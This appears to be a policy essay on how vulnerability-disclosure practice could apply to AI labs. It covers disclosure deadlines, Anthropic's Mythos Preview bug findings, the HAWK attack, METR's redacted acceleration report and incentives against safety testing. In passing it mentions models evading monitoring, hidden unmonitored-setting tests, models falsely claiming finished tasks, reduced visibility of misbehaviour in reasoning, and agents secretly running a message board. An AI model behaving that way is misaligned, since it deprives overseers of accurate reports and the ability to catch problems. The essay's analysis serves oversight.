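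### From private report to publication

A researcher who finds a flaw can report it to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that makes the software. If the vendor doesn't answer, the researcher can ask CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, for help. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes what happens next. Staff check the report and decide whether to take the case. If they take it, they contact the vendor and plan to publish 45 days after first trying to reach it, which gives the vendor time to write a fix. A week or two before publication, they send a draft to the vendor and the researcher for comments. On the agreed date, public advisories explain the problem and how to get the fix.

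A vendor can't prevent publication by doing nothing. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists. It may publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the repair requires changing an established standard.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw it reports. According to the notice it sends with each report (Google Project Zero, 2019), if users can get a fix before the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so people have time to install it. Otherwise, it publishes them on day 90.

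Anthropic's models now find so many software flaws that the company has its own policy for disclosing them, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Flaws it reports before 1 January 2027 have a 90-day deadline. For later reports, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days if it isn't, though it may allow two more weeks if the vendor is making progress. It generally waits 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details.

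The same serious flaw could therefore become public on very different days:

| Who reports the flaw | Vendor fixes it on day 20 | Vendor fixes it on day 85 | Vendor never fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Day 45 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Project Zero | Day 50 | Day 115 | Day 90 |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | Day 50 | Day 30, or day 44 with an extension | Day 30, or day 44 with an extension |

Project Zero has also begun to tell the public earlier that a flaw exists. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The notice is mainly for companies that build on other companies' products. For example, a chip maker may have fixed a flaw while phone makers that use the chip haven't yet passed on the fix. Willis doesn't expect the notices to help attackers,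 because everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws.

In Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier liked the extra pressure on vendors but pointed out that Google isn't neutral, since it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. The trial has continued, and Google Project Zero's running list of notices, *Reporting Transparency* (2025), included new reports to Apple when the team updated it on 3 November 2026.

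### Whether publication speeds up repairs

The best-known study of this question is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010). They combined records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to estimate how likely a vendor that hadn't yet fixed a flaw was to release a fix at any given moment. Publishing the flaw made a fix nearly two and a half times as likely. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released fixes faster than closed-source companies.

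If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a fix each day while a flaw was secret, it would take 69 days for the cumulative chance of a fix to reach 50%. If publishing the flaw raised the daily chance to 2.5%, it would take 28 days.

The Shape of Code (2016), a software engineering blog, plotted data from the study and found that the raw curve did not match the popular belief that publicity makes vendors fix flaws faster. But a vendor that fixes a flaw within 45 days never reaches CERT/CC's deadline, so the flaws that become public without a fix tend to belong to slow vendors, which can make the raw comparison misleading. Arora and colleagues' estimate is more believable because it compares vendors' behaviour before and after publication, although no statistical model can remove this problem completely.

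*A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) reports that in 2021 vendors took an average of 52 days to fix vulnerabilities that Project Zero reported, down from about 80 three years earlier. The analysis had no comparison group, so general improvements in the industry may explain part of the drop.

A deadline might have a similar effect on a lab that has a good monitor but keeps postponing the decision to use it. The lab could avoid an embarrassing announcement by turning the monitor on before the deadline.

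### What attackers do before and after publication

Many attackers don't wait for a flaw to become public. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. For 23.4% of them, there was evidence of an attack on or before the day the flaw became public. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

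Google's security firm Mandiant estimates that in 2025, the average attack on a flaw began seven days before the vendor released a fix (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). In 2018, the average was 63 days after the fix, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's 2025 figure is more alarming than Garrity's, but the two are compatible because a few very early attacks can greatly lower an average. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth 97 days before it, the average would also be seven days before.

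Publishing a flaw still gives new attackers a chance to exploit it. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study in which, for about nine of 15 months, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders fixed them. Which side was faster depended partly on when someone released code for exploiting a flaw, since many organisations are slow to install available fixes.

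Whether a private report is better than publication depends partly on how likely attackers are to know about the flaw already. Suppose, to simplify, that attackers who know about a flaw do $1 million of damage a day until the vendor fixes it. If a researcher publishes at once, all attackers learn about it, but the publicity gets it fixed in 30 days, so the damage is $30 million. If the researcher reports it privately, the fix takes 60 days. With a 20% chance that attackers already know, the expected damage is $12 million (20% of $60 million). The private report is therefore better, unless the chance is above 50%.

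Researchers disagree about how high that chance usually is. When CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule, the security trainer Alan Paller objected in Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". Once attackers are known to be using a flaw, most of the reason to wait disappears, and Anthropic aims for a seven-day deadline in those cases.

### Flaws that governments keep or collect

Government agencies sometimes want to use a flaw for spying or police work, but they can't do so for long if they tell the vendor about it. The United States uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017. An agency submits a new flaw to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), and other agencies have five business days to claim an interest. If the agencies can't agree, a board of officials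 from intelligence, law enforcement, defence and civilian departments considers how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how useful it is for intelligence. The board votes if it can't reach consensus.

If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year. The public learns very little about these decisions. The government reported in 2025 that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had first come up for review in earlier years. It has not published the number it kept secret.

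The greatest danger of keeping software flaws secret is that someone may steal the information. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before hackers obtained EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the hackers published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used it against more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix, including many in British hospitals. An AI lab with a long private list of flaws faces the same danger.

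Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A fuller report is due within 72 hours, and a final one within 14 days of a fix or another remedy becoming available. Reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Companies must also tell affected users about the flaw and any steps they can take to protect themselves.

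The Cyber Resilience Act covers products on the EU market, so it does not apply to a model that never leaves a lab. Its reporting duty also starts only when an attack is under way. But a rule for labs could copy two of the Act's requirements: manufacturers must send a short warning before the full report, and they must tell the authorities immediately, even though the authorities may need to keep the details confidential.

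### Mythos Preview and its restricted release

Anthropic disclosed different amounts about Mythos Preview to different groups. On 7 April, it announced publicly in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. It published technical details only for some flaws that vendors had already fixed. It shared the model with 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. By the time of the announcement, many partners had been using the model for several weeks, and Anthropic had discussed it with US officials.

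For unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short string calculated from a longer text. It is practically impossible to recover the text from a good hash, and changing a single letter of the text produces a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had the same text earlier. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains the system. A lab could use the same system to register its plan for a safety test without revealing it, though this wouldn't stop the lab from running the test privately beforehand. If the text is short, the lab should add some random characters so that nobody can guess it.

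Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported restricting the model because he thought the software industry needed time to prepare. But according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, Anthropic initially required participants to keep their findings confidential, and critics worried that this left smaller organisations exposed. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in a letter to Amodei that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic relaxed the confidentiality terms in May. According to Tech Brew, its spokeswoman said that partners had originally asked for them.

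The complaint was reasonable, because an organisation outside the programme knew that a dangerous tool existed but couldn't use it, and insiders who found a flaw in shared software couldn't freely warn that organisation. Anthropic has since widened access. From October 2026, qualifying security professionals could apply for one of three tiers, which include newer and stronger models with fewer safeguards blocking security work.

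Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, which to its knowledge had fixed 629 of them, or 12%. Its models had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real, but only 1,862 of the reviewed flaws had been reported to the projects. The other 3,225 reported flaws went to the projects directly, without the same independent check. Anthropic says limited capacity has delayed some reports of confirmed flaws.

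A disclosure deadline doesn't help with that backlog, because it starts only when someone reports the flaw. Anthropic's shorter deadlines from 2027 will put more pressure on projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The company plans to limit how many reports it sends at once, but slower reporting leaves more unfixed flaws on its private list. In June, VulnCheck complained that ten flaws were still unpublished after Anthropic's self-imposed 90-day deadline.

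So far, there is little evidence that the programme has helped attackers. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Garrity concluded that the danger had been overhyped. But we would also expect a low rate if private reporting worked. The data end in June, when Anthropic had published identifiers for only 126 of its findings, and many attacks begin months after publication.

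### HAWK and the problem of flaws that take years to fix

HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. It was a candidate for a US standard that would resist attacks by quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, though experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years.

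Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and made it public on 28 July, giving them between four and eight weeks' notice. It informed the standards contest's public mailing list on the day of publication and shared advance copies with the US government and industry partners. The designers, who included researchers at Leiden University, withdrew HAWK, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of conference slides, dates the end of HAWK's candidacy to 29 July.

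This was an easy case for full disclosure. No real system used HAWK, so an attacker could not have harmed anyone, and the designers could solve the problem by withdrawing it. A long delay would only have wasted the time of people still evaluating it. Other researchers were also looking for weaknesses. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate attack that relied on four unproved assumptions.

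The short delay also gave people time to check the work. The HAWK attack was fairly easy to confirm because Anthropic could run it from start to finish. In the same project, Mythos Preview took a week to find an attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct. A law requiring labs to publish such discoveries immediately would produce many false alarms.

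Anthropic raises the harder question of what to do if a model breaks encryption already in use. Replacing it could take years, so a 90-day deadline would expire long before most users were safe. Keeping the attack secret for that long would be a gamble, because another lab's model might find it for a similar price. Even a vague warning would be risky, because naming the broken cipher would tell every well-equipped government which cipher to attack with its own models, whereas learning that a web browser has a flaw hardly helps attackers. Standards bodies and affected governments would need the details first, and the public might have to wait until a replacement was ready to install.

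### How a capability differs from a flaw

The HAWK announcement revealed both a weakness in one scheme and an ability of Anthropic's model. The designers could withdraw the scheme, but nobody could withdraw the ability, because a lab that restricts its own model or adds filters can't stop another lab from training a model that does the same things. Anthropic warned when it announced Mythos Preview that such abilities would soon spread. Four months later, OpenAI couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra.

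Delaying disclosure is therefore less useful for a capability than for a flaw. It helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare, for instance by repairing software before attackers have a similar model. Thousands of organisations may need to prepare, and most of them can't do so for something they haven't heard of.

News of a capability is also more useful to rivals than news of a flaw, since people already expect software to have bugs. Attackers without a comparable model gain much less from news of a capability than rival labs do, so the main risk of a general announcement is that it speeds up the race between labs.

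The largest difference is who controls the timing. Project Zero's deadline works because an outside researcher knows about the flaw and can publish without the vendor's permission. When a lab discovers a dangerous ability in its own model, it is both the finder and the company that disclosure could hurt. Unless an embedded evaluator or an employee also knows, nobody outside management can enforce a deadline. The law would have to set one, perhaps counting from when the lab confirms a test result or starts using the model internally.

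Safety tools fit the comparison better. A lab can usually say that it has a filter for weapons questions without helping anyone get past it, much as Project Zero can name a product without describing the flaw. But if a hidden test checks whether a model will misbehave in a setting that appears unmonitored, a detailed public description could end up in the model's training data and spoil the test. The lab could still disclose that it runs hidden tests of that general kind.

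### Sorting facts by danger

Delaying disclosure makes sense only if something will change in the meantime. If a fact gives attackers little practical help, a lab should publish it as soon as it has verified it. If publication would be dangerous now but much safer after a repair, the lab should tell the people who can make the repair immediately and everyone else on a fixed date. If publication would be dangerous and no repair is likely, the lab should share the fact only with recipients who have a duty to keep it secret.

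| Fact | When to disclose it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model has a dangerous new ability, in general terms | Publicly, at once | Attackers can't use the model, and defenders can prepare |
| A safety tool exists, whether it is in use, and its overall test results | Publicly, at once | Doesn't show how to get past the tool |
| A flaw in another organisation's software | To the vendor at once; publicly after a deadline | The vendor can fix it |
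| A way to defeat a lab's safeguard | To affected labs at once; publicly after a fix or a deadline | The labs can strengthen the safeguard |
| Exact workings of a safeguard in use | Only in confidence | Helps people avoid it for as long as the lab uses it |
| Instructions for a weapon that a model produced in a test | Only in confidence | No fix would make them safe to publish |

By this rule, Anthropic was right to announce Mythos Preview's abilities while withholding unfixed flaws. It could have made a general announcement before 7 April, once it had confirmed what the model could do. The best argument for the delay is that a few weeks let partners begin repairs before the news attracted attackers. A lab might also need time to improve its security if an announcement would make thieves more interested in the model. In either case, the lab should tell a regulator immediately and set a date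 for the public announcement, so that a delay of weeks doesn't stretch into years.

Facts held in confidence also need a review date. The US government's yearly review of the software flaws it keeps secret would be too slow for AI, since a safeguard may be obsolete within months and a rival may already have published something similar. A review every 90 days would fit the quarterly schedule that some reporting proposals use. Someone other than the lab should decide whether a fact stays confidential, because the lab may want to hide something embarrassing.

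This sorting depends only on danger. A legislature might also want to allow a further delay so that a lab can keep a valuable discovery from competitors.

### Reporting flaws in the models themselves

AI models also have flaws, such as jailbreaks and a tendency to reveal private data. Researchers report some of these to labs, but the arrangements for doing so are less developed than for software. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, jailbreaks and other safety problems go to a different address from ordinary security bugs.

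*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a fuller system for reporting flaws in AI models. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of harms and promise not to take legal action against people who test their models in good faith. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every company that might be affected, because a trick that defeats one model often works on others.

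A lab that runs a model on its own servers can block a jailbreak for every user at once, so it doesn't need the extra 30 days that Project Zero allows for people to install a software fix. But a filter may block only the exact wording of the reported jailbreak, and a lab can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. Fixed deadlines would still be useful for jailbreaks that labs can block, as long as the published report leaves out working examples for models that remain vulnerable.

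Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* comes closest to covering unused safety tools. It proposes that AI developers tell each other about significant risks and the measures that reduce them, modeled on coordinated disclosure, and describes a pilot with other labs. A lab that found a new way for models to evade monitoring would share the discovery and any monitor that caught it, so that rivals could protect their models before the public learned the details. But the arrangement is voluntary, and a lab that has quietly decided not to use its monitor has little reason to send it to competitors.

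## What secrecy protects and what it hides from the public

Labs also keep facts secret to stay ahead of each other, even when publishing them would help no attacker. The clearest example is METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the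 unreleased models.

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 the models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks have answers that a computer can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

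The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year now brings as much progress as nearly 23 months did at the old rate, with a range of 18 to 34 months across the interval.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

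METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. If progress has doubled, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

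In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This may be METR's most worrying finding, and it is one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suspects that METR's unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than its public one. That may be right, but METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published scores are good evidence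 that progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence that it has doubled.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

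The public wording is hard to call false, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could not have told from it whether the real figure was 1.97 or 1.3. Anthropic could have published its estimate and its doubts while losing almost no competitive advantage, because the size of a speed-up doesn't show anyone how to achieve it.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, Chan and Huamani (2026) write that METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Mowshowitz quotes Cotra,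 who read METR's November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had also passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

An evaluator can agree with a lab's conclusion and still find the evidence for it poor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic's staff survey was small, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. Someone who heard only that METR agreed would not have known that its agreement depended on evidence outside the report.

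### Anthropic's reason for redacting

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It could list but not describe some evidence, including key measures of training progress, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods rather than computing power), and forecasts for future models.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, repeated the company's reason for the redactions, which is that the information could accelerate other developers, but he admitted that they made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible. A rival would want to know which changes sped up Anthropic's research, and if it copied them, the whole industry would move faster at a time when Anthropic's chief executive is asking it to slow down. The redactions also didn't make the main finding more comfortable for Anthropic, since METR published a higher estimate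 than the company had.

But the same redactions protect Anthropic's profits, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities research. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about this, so nobody knows whether the result would have embarrassed the company.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, asked Anthropic for the full METR safety report or an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December. White gave one reason for all the redactions, the risk of helping other developers, and called the loss of outside verification "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

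Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason to keep something out of print "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee with a duty to examine AI. This is correct on that point, because MPs don't build AI models. Anthropic could reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that the committee may lack secure storage or staff who can interpret the report. Those would be good reasons to negotiate over security or choose a better-equipped recipient, but not to keep the evidence from every public body. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the report, an idea from the journalist Kelsey Piper.

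### What distillation needs

Much of the American worry about disclosure concerns China. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

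People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters cites a US official who said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. All three sources are anonymous, and the official speaks for a government that wants tighter controls, so the question remains open.

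Distillation takes a huge number of a model's answers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would total a billion tokens. A document as long as the Mythos Preview system card has perhaps 150,000, and most of them describe the model rather than show its answers. A test score is a single number, so nobody can use it to train another model to do mathematics.

A score might show a competitor which model to target, but the competitor would still have to wait for access. A lab can also reveal that it has an unused monitor, and how often the monitor worked, without publishing the model's answers.

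Some disclosures would help distillers. A lab shouldn't publish large collections of an internal model's answers, especially with the model's full written reasoning. It also shouldn't reveal exactly how it spots accounts that are distilling its models, since that would help people avoid detection.

The disagreement over China also affects the value of keeping research secret. If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, Chinese companies are catching up mostly through models that anyone can use, and redacting a report about research methods does little to stop them. If distillation is only one factor, the methods may matter more and Anthropic has a stronger case for hiding them, but labs don't have much reason to hide scores in either case.

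### Does news of a lead make labs race?

News that one lab is far ahead might lead others to cut safety work to catch up. But secrecy can have the same effect, because a lab that doesn't know how advanced its rivals are may assume they are ahead.

Suppose Lab B will cut its safety testing if it expects Lab A to be more than two months ahead. Lab B thinks Lab A is equally likely to be level or six months ahead, so it expects a lead of three months and cuts its testing. If Lab A had to publish its position, Lab B would cut testing only if the lead were real, so disclosure would prevent the cut half the time. Now suppose Lab B sees only a 10% chance that Lab A is six months ahead, and otherwise thinks they are level. It expects a lead of about 18 days, so it keeps testing without disclosure. Disclosure could then only cause a cut, which would happen one time in ten.

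The effect of disclosure depends on what rivals already believe. Mowshowitz points out that METR's findings matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. Most of the people surprised were outside the labs. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders also had incomplete data. Mowshowitz explains that, from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. The scores of internal models made that argument very hard to sustain.

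If rivals had already guessed most of this, keeping it secret did far more to mislead the public and its representatives than to slow the race. But nobody has measured what the labs believed about each other, and a lab that sped up after reading METR's report would probably not announce it.

When OpenAI published its perplexity figures in November, Anthropic published its own in response and offered to work on shared measures. Such an offer is easy to make, but it is some evidence that news about a rival can also lead to talks about limits. Anthropic also let METR publish the finding that its progress had roughly doubled, so it presumably did not think the headline result alone would do much to provoke its competitors.

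The racing argument is stronger when the news would be a surprise, such as a sudden jump in one lab's ability to automate research. It could be reasonable for the lab to wait a short time before telling the public, provided it tells a regulator at once.

### Value to rivals and value to overseers

Anthropic treats commercial sensitivity as a reason to redact information without weighing how much outsiders need it, but both should count. In the table below, a fact is valuable to rivals if it would help them build a more capable model sooner, and to overseers if it would help a government, an evaluator or the public judge the danger.

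| | Low value to overseers | High value to overseers |
|---|---|---|
| High value to rivals | Training code; the exact mix of training data | What made research faster; details of bottlenecks; forecasts for the next model |
| Low value to rivals | Scores on tests that every model now passes; a model's internal code name | The size of the speed-up; each internal model's overall score and the date staff began using it; test results for an unused monitor |

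Labs have a good case for keeping training code and data mixes secret. Regulators rarely need them, and each additional copy could be stolen. Labs could safely publish code names and scores on easy tests, but requiring them to do so would only lengthen documents that few people have time to read.

The size of a speed-up, overall scores and results for unused monitors should normally be public. Anthropic's own choices support this. It let METR publish a chart of internal models' scores and dates, though it redacted most of the other important evidence. However, whether results should be public can depend on how detailed they are. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. Publishing all of them might show competitors which skills Anthropic had been working on, whereas one overall score would reveal much less.

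The hardest facts to decide about are those that governments and rival labs both want, which include most of what Anthropic redacted. A forecast that the next model will do most of a researcher's job would be very useful to a government, but it could also tell a rival that a particular approach was working. Confidential disclosure is most useful for facts like these, because the public could still get the conclusion and a rough range while a regulator and outside evaluators read the rest.

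Some safety techniques are also hard cases. Unlike a monitor, a training method that stops a model from falsely claiming to have finished a task could also make the model better at programming. A lab might then fairly keep the method confidential, but it could still publish how much the method reduced false claims.

It is harder to judge whether a lab should disclose how it divides its computing power. The total amount might alarm competitors, but they would learn little about how to train a model from the percentage that goes to safety research, and the public would learn a lot about the lab's priorities. Anthropic's decision to drop METR's check is harder to defend on competitive grounds than its redaction of algorithmic progress.

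Secrets also lose value to rivals over time. If Anthropic is making two years' worth of progress in one, a competitor may have little use in late 2027 for the methods Anthropic was using in October 2026. Evaluators could still use that evidence to check whether METR had judged it well. A redaction could therefore expire after a year unless the lab showed why the passage was still sensitive.

### Who should decide on redactions

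At present the lab usually decides what stays secret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic has given the six employees wide access but can still require certain redactions. This arrangement is quick and probably persuades labs to show evaluators more than they otherwise would, but the company making the decision is the one with the most to gain from secrecy.

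A rule could require the lab to state its reasons for redactions, as SB 53 already does in general terms. Anthropic's reply to Parliament shows the weakness of a general reason, because one sentence covered every redaction in the report. Reasons for each passage would be more useful. An expert could weigh a claim like "This figure would show which stage of training we improved," and a lab would find it awkward to give a similar reason for withholding the share of its computing power that goes to safety. But a lab with good lawyers could produce a plausible reason for almost any redaction, and a reader who can't see the passage has no way to prove it wrong.

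Only someone who has read the missing text can judge whether the lab needed to remove it. Evaluators have done part of this job before. METR (2026) read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its March review covered the redactions in the public version. METR could comment on Anthropic's redactions but not overrule them.

METR would not be the ideal judge of such disputes. It depends on labs for access, and it acknowledged in November that it could lose some of it by criticising redactions. One member of its team had also received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. That person turned it down, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work, but small groups of experts will often have ties like this. A regulator or a judge wouldn't need the lab's goodwill. Trade-secret law would probably allow such a system if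 labs knew the rules before they handed anything over.

An independent decision-maker could also order partial disclosure. If an exact measure of algorithmic progress would help rivals, the evaluator might publish a range, or report only whether the measure had risen faster than the overall score. A lab has little incentive to look for such compromises when it decides alone or only has to state its reasons.

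The main drawback would be delay. METR published its assessment a week after finishing its work at Anthropic, and a dispute over many passages could take months. To avoid this, the evaluator could publish at once with all the lab's redactions in place, and the regulator could rule within 30 days on any that the evaluator had challenged. The redactions should stay in place during those 30 days, because a passage can't be made secret again once rivals have read it.

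## Whether labs would look less, and who would check

An official can rule on a redaction only if the lab has found something and written it down. A lab that expects trouble from bad results could avoid it by running fewer tests, so a disclosure law might leave everyone knowing less.

### Why a duty to report could discourage testing

The argument has four premises:

- A lab has to report only what it knows.
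- Reporting bad news can lose the lab customers and bring lawsuits or new restrictions.
- The lab decides what to test and how thoroughly.
- For some tests, the cost of reporting a bad result is greater than the value to the lab of knowing it.

The objection that disclosure rules would lead labs to test less applies well to SB 53, since a lab that hasn't assessed an internal model has no assessment to summarise. But labs will keep measuring how well their models write code, because they sell that ability and use it themselves. They have much less reason to test a monitor they would rather not pay for, so the objection is stronger for safety tools than for capabilities.

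Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a problem, and finding the problem early would save the lab $30 million. On average, the lab gains $2 million by running the test. Now suppose the lab has to report the problem, which would cost it $25 million in fines and lost business. It would then lose $0.5 million on average by running the test, so it would skip it.

A duty to test would solve this if the lab expected to pay more than $0.5 million for skipping the test. The test would also be worth running again if the regulator rewarded prompt reporting by waiving enough of the fines to bring the cost of reporting below $20 million.

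Penalties for false statements are meant to deter labs from running a test and hiding the result. If disclosing the result would cost a lab $25 million, and hiding it carries a one-in-five chance of being found out and losing the same amount, the extra penalty must exceed $100 million for disclosure to be cheaper on average. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Heavy penalties for false statements could, on their own, make labs even less likely to test. Labs benefit from knowing their test results, but a lab that can't safely hide a bad result may decide not to run the test at all. A law with such penalties therefore also needs to require testing.

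AB 1 would require a risk assessment before internal use, though a lab could still choose easy tests. A lab could also detect less misbehaviour without dropping any tests. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its Astra model revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. A monitor that reads Astra's reasoning will probably miss more as a result, though there is no evidence that OpenAI wanted this in order to have less to report.

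### What chemical companies did under a similar duty

Since the 1970s, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has required American companies that make, import, process or distribute a chemical to tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment.

EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that the threshold for reporting is low. Preliminary results count, and a company shouldn't carry out an exhaustive risk assessment or weigh the chemical's economic benefits before reporting. Serious effects such as cancer in test animals count even if the chemical is still in research and the company believes nobody comes into contact with it. An equivalent rule for AI would cover dangers in unreleased models.

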